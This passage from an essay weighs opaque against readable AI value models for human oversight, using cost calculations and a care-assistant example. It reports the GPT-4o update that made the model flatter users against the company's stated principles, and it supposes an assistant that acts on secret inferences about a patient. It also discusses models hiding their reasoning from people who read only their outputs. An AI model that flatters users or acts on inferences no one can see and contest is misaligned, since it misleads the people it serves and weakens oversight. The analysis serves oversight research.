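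Outside tests may also become less informative as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) expects models to do more of their reasoning internally, where people who read only their outputs can't see it. He notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Where opacity does little harm

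Opacity matters least when people can check the outcome, undo an error and keep using the model in situations like those they tested. Some uses meet all of these conditions and others meet hardly any:

| Use of the value model | Can people check the outcome? | Can they undo an error? | Does use resemble testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a film | Yes, the same evening | Yes | Usually |
| Deciding whether to phone a patient's daughter | Only partly, since nobody knows what silence would have led to | No, she can't forget what she heard | Until the home or the patient changes |
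| Training a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people | Slowly, and mostly in total | Partly | No, because training changes the answers |

The GPT-4o update belongs in the last row. OpenAI could restore the old model within a day, but it couldn't take back advice that people had already followed. The rollback limited the harm because the behaviour was obvious enough to be noticed within days. A model that never recommended a doctor might have stayed in use for months, since few users would notice the omission.

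An opaque value model blocks oversight most seriously when its errors are hard to detect in single decisions and hard to reverse, and when its users are applying it to new situations. Access to the training data can partly make up for the opacity. An auditor who can search an opaque model's training data may learn more than one who has only a short list of principles and no way to check where they came from.

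### Contesting what a system has inferred

The people whose values a system infers have another reason to want a readable model. Suppose the assistant concludes that the father secretly wants his daughter to be more involved, so it calls her when he misses a dose of his antidepressant. He can complain about the call. But if the conclusion exists only in a neural network's weights, he can't read it and dispute it, and the developer can't be sure that the assistant won't act on it again.

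Better predictions don't resolve his complaint. The conclusion might be true of most patients with his record but false of him. Even if it is true of him, he may never have agreed to let a machine guess at it and act on the guess. He may also want to change. For example, he may have always kept his illnesses from his family and now have decided to stop. An assistant that keeps accurately predicting his old choices would hold him to them.

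Settings can give the patient some control without showing him the model. After the sycophancy incident, OpenAI pointed to ChatGPT's custom instructions and said it would let users choose from several default personalities. The patient could likewise tell his assistant never to call about antidepressants. That instruction might fix every decision he cares about, and for many people that would be enough. But it wouldn't tell him what the assistant had inferred, or whether that inference was also affecting decisions he hadn't thought to mention. He can object to those only if somebody can show him the inference in words that accurately describe what the model uses.

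### Published principles and learned values

One might argue that nobody needs to read the value model itself, because AI companies already publish readable accounts of the values they want their models to have. The Model Spec, for example, sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and anyone can read it and criticise it line by line.

OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic update, but the reward signals had trained the model to behave differently. OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that it needed strong evaluations to support them.

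Training on good principles doesn't remove this gap either. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The patient needs to know what his assistant learned, which he can't find out from a published text describing the company's intentions.

Published principles still give an overseer something to test behaviour against. Because OpenAI had published the Model Spec, critics could call the flattery a failure by the company's own standard. Otherwise, OpenAI could have described the flattery as a friendlier personality that users liked.

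### When a readable model is worth its errors

Suppose a readable value model makes 4 more errors per 100 decisions than a dense one, and each error causes 1 unit of loss. Choosing the readable model then adds 4 units of loss per 100 decisions.

Suppose also that either model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that tests would miss. Someone who reads the readable model would find and repair the flaw half the time, and nobody would find it in the dense one. If the flaw would cost L per 100 decisions, reading saves on average:

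0.1 × 0.5 × L = 0.05L

This exceeds 4 when L is greater than 80, so the readable model is worth its extra errors if the harm from the flaw would exceed 80 per 100 decisions. L includes only the harm done before somebody notices the flaw and stops it. If staff would spot the flaw after a tenth of the decisions, it would have to do ten times as much harm per decision to justify choosing the readable model.

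The answer also depends heavily on how good the readers are. The 41% in this table is the earlier invented figure for a patient's four-step check. The 13% is the success rate of a single AI agent in the 2025 audit, borrowed here as a pessimistic guess:

| Chance that reading finds the flaw | The flaw must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80 |
| 41% | 98 |
| 13% | 308 |

If a flaw made an assistant suggest duller films, with a loss of 20 per 100 decisions, the dense model would be the better choice in every row. If the flaw made the care assistant stay silent in one extra emergency per 100 decisions, with a loss of 100 each time, the readable model would be worth having in the first two rows but not in the third.
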